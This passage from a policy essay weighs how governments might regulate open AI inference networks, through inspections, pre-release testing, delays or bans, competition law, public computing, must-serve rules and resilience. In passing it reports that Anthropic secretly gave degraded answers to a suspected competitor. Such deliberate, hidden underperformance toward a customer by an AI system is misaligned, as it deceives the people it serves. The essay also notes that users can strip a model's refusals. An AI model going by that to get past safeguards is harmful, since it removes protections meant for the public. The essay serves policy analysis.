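Inference is harder to spot than training because it needs few machines and sends little data. An eight-chip server producing 967 tokens per second per chip sends out only about 31 kilobytes of text a second, roughly as much as streamed music. Secret training also needs many employees, any of whom might report it. American financial regulators, for example, pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. An inference host usually knows too little about its customers to report anything.

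Inspections have a precedent in nuclear arms control, and MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* envisages the United States and China inspecting suspicious sites under a treaty. Evidence from one site can expose the rest of a secret training run. An open inference network is barely hidden, but inspectors would have to deal with hosts in dozens of countries, and new hosts could replace any they shut down.

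One advantage for investigators is that they can join an open network. On a network of 100 equal hosts with ordinary hardware, police running one of them could read about 1 per cent of the prompts. Most of those prompts would come from people who had done nothing wrong, so a court would have good reason to restrict the practice. Enclaves would make reading the prompts harder but not impossible, because they aren't designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks by whoever holds the machine.

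### Limits before developers publish weights

A rule that applies before a developer publishes a model's weights affects gateways, networks with no operator and private machines equally, but it covers only future models.

The mildest version is compulsory testing. Testers would need to try the model with its refusals removed, since users could remove them too. If the results were worrying, the developer could delay publication while software companies fixed the flaws the model could find. Meanwhile, the developer could give access in stages, first to security teams and then to customers through its own servers, where it could still watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Some companies already do parts of this voluntarily. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights because of safety concerns.

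A compulsory delay would help the companies that the networks hope to weaken. If every open model came out six months later, the best one would be about nine months behind the frontier instead of three. OpenAI and Anthropic would face much less competition during that time. Moonshot could still sell access to Kimi from its own servers, but it is short of chips, so the delay would hurt it more than a company with plenty. Neither the networks nor conventional hosts such as Fireworks could sell the delayed models until their release. A permanent ban would have the same effects for longer.

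A ban on publishing models wouldn't achieve much if only one country imposed it, unless that country were China. If only the United States did, the networks would lose Ergo but still have Kimi, which is stronger. China could stop Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba from publishing their models, and the networks would then depend on American developers.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, oppose strict limits on release. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they accept that voluntary testing could give defenders time to prepare. But they expect rival countries to match frontier models within months, so governments that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would need ever stricter controls, including licensing models, restricting open weights and perhaps even limiting where researchers could move.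 Kapoor and Narayanan want stronger justification for a measure if it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who did nothing wrong or bypasses normal lawmaking. A waiting period would need that justification even if a legislature passed it, because it would act on predicted harm and restrict people who did nothing wrong.

They are replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks governments may have to keep some AI products off the market because models develop dangerous abilities their developers didn't foresee. That is a better argument for testing than for a general ban, since testing is how people find such abilities. It does support a short delay, because a developer that discovers a problem after publishing the weights can't take them back.

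### Spreading power without anonymous hosts

A government worried about the power of a few companies could also use competition law to block mergers, forbid exclusive deals for chips, or stop a cloud company from favouring its own models. These measures would affect the markets for chips and cloud computing, where the networks have little influence. But competition cases often take years, and courts cannot make frontier training cheap. The United States and the European Union have large enough markets to impose terms on the leading companies, while a small country acting alone might only lose access to their products.

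Public computing would be quicker to set up. At Rahman's prices, which include servers and networking, 760 H100s would cost about $38 million, excluding buildings, electricity and staff. A public service of that size could hold about 31 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro and serve universities, clinics and small firms through named accounts. Training a frontier model would cost vastly more, so the research commons Konwinski wants would need a much larger budget or several governments to share the cost. Countries with very few AI chips of their own would have the most to gain from sharing.

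A law could also require the largest developers to serve any lawful customer on published terms, much as telephone companies must, and to give reasons when they refuse. Such a law would have barred Anthropic from secretly giving worse answers to a customer it suspected of building a competing model. Developers would lose some freedom to turn away customers who seemed dangerous. If the law let them refuse for safety reasons, a regulator would have to decide which reasons were genuine.

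All these policies would leave the networks alone and give most customers less reason to use them. They would do little for a dissident, who might not trust a public service that keeps records under her name. Guaranteed access would also have failed in June, when the government itself cut customers off.

### Strengthening society's defences

Some harm will get past all these rules, partly because nobody can recall the models already on people's computers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence and want it to become central. They have a stake in the argument, because their article announces a research organisation that will work on resilience, but others made a similar case earlier. *Societal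 Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) noted that many approaches focus on changing how developers build and release AI, and proposed also improving society's ability to adapt.

The essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives examples from computer security and biology. Computer worms once caused billions of dollars of damage, and defenders responded with safer browsers, faster fixes and rewards for people who reported flaws. For years, automated tools have been better than humans at finding some flaws. Anyone can download these tools, but they have mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. In biology, companies could screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully and governments could track dangerous materials. Both measures would work whether a criminal got advice from a network, a home computer or a textbook.

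Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could take leading shopping sites offline, and many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. They count it as an advantage that resilience puts no costs on AI companies, but hospitals and taxpayers then pay for defences against other people's products. Resilience is also much harder for a president to arrange than an order to one company, because it needs many public bodies to spend money and work together, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider a weakness of the American government.

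Stronger defences can't prevent every kind of harm. No software update would have protected the woman in Munich, although quick removal of the image could limit how many people saw it. The benefit is clearer for cyberattacks. Epoch AI's Firefox attacks worked on copies that lacked a published fix. A hospital that installs such a fix on the day it comes out is safe from that attack, wherever the attacker runs the model. Its government can pay for the staff who install it without any other country's agreement.
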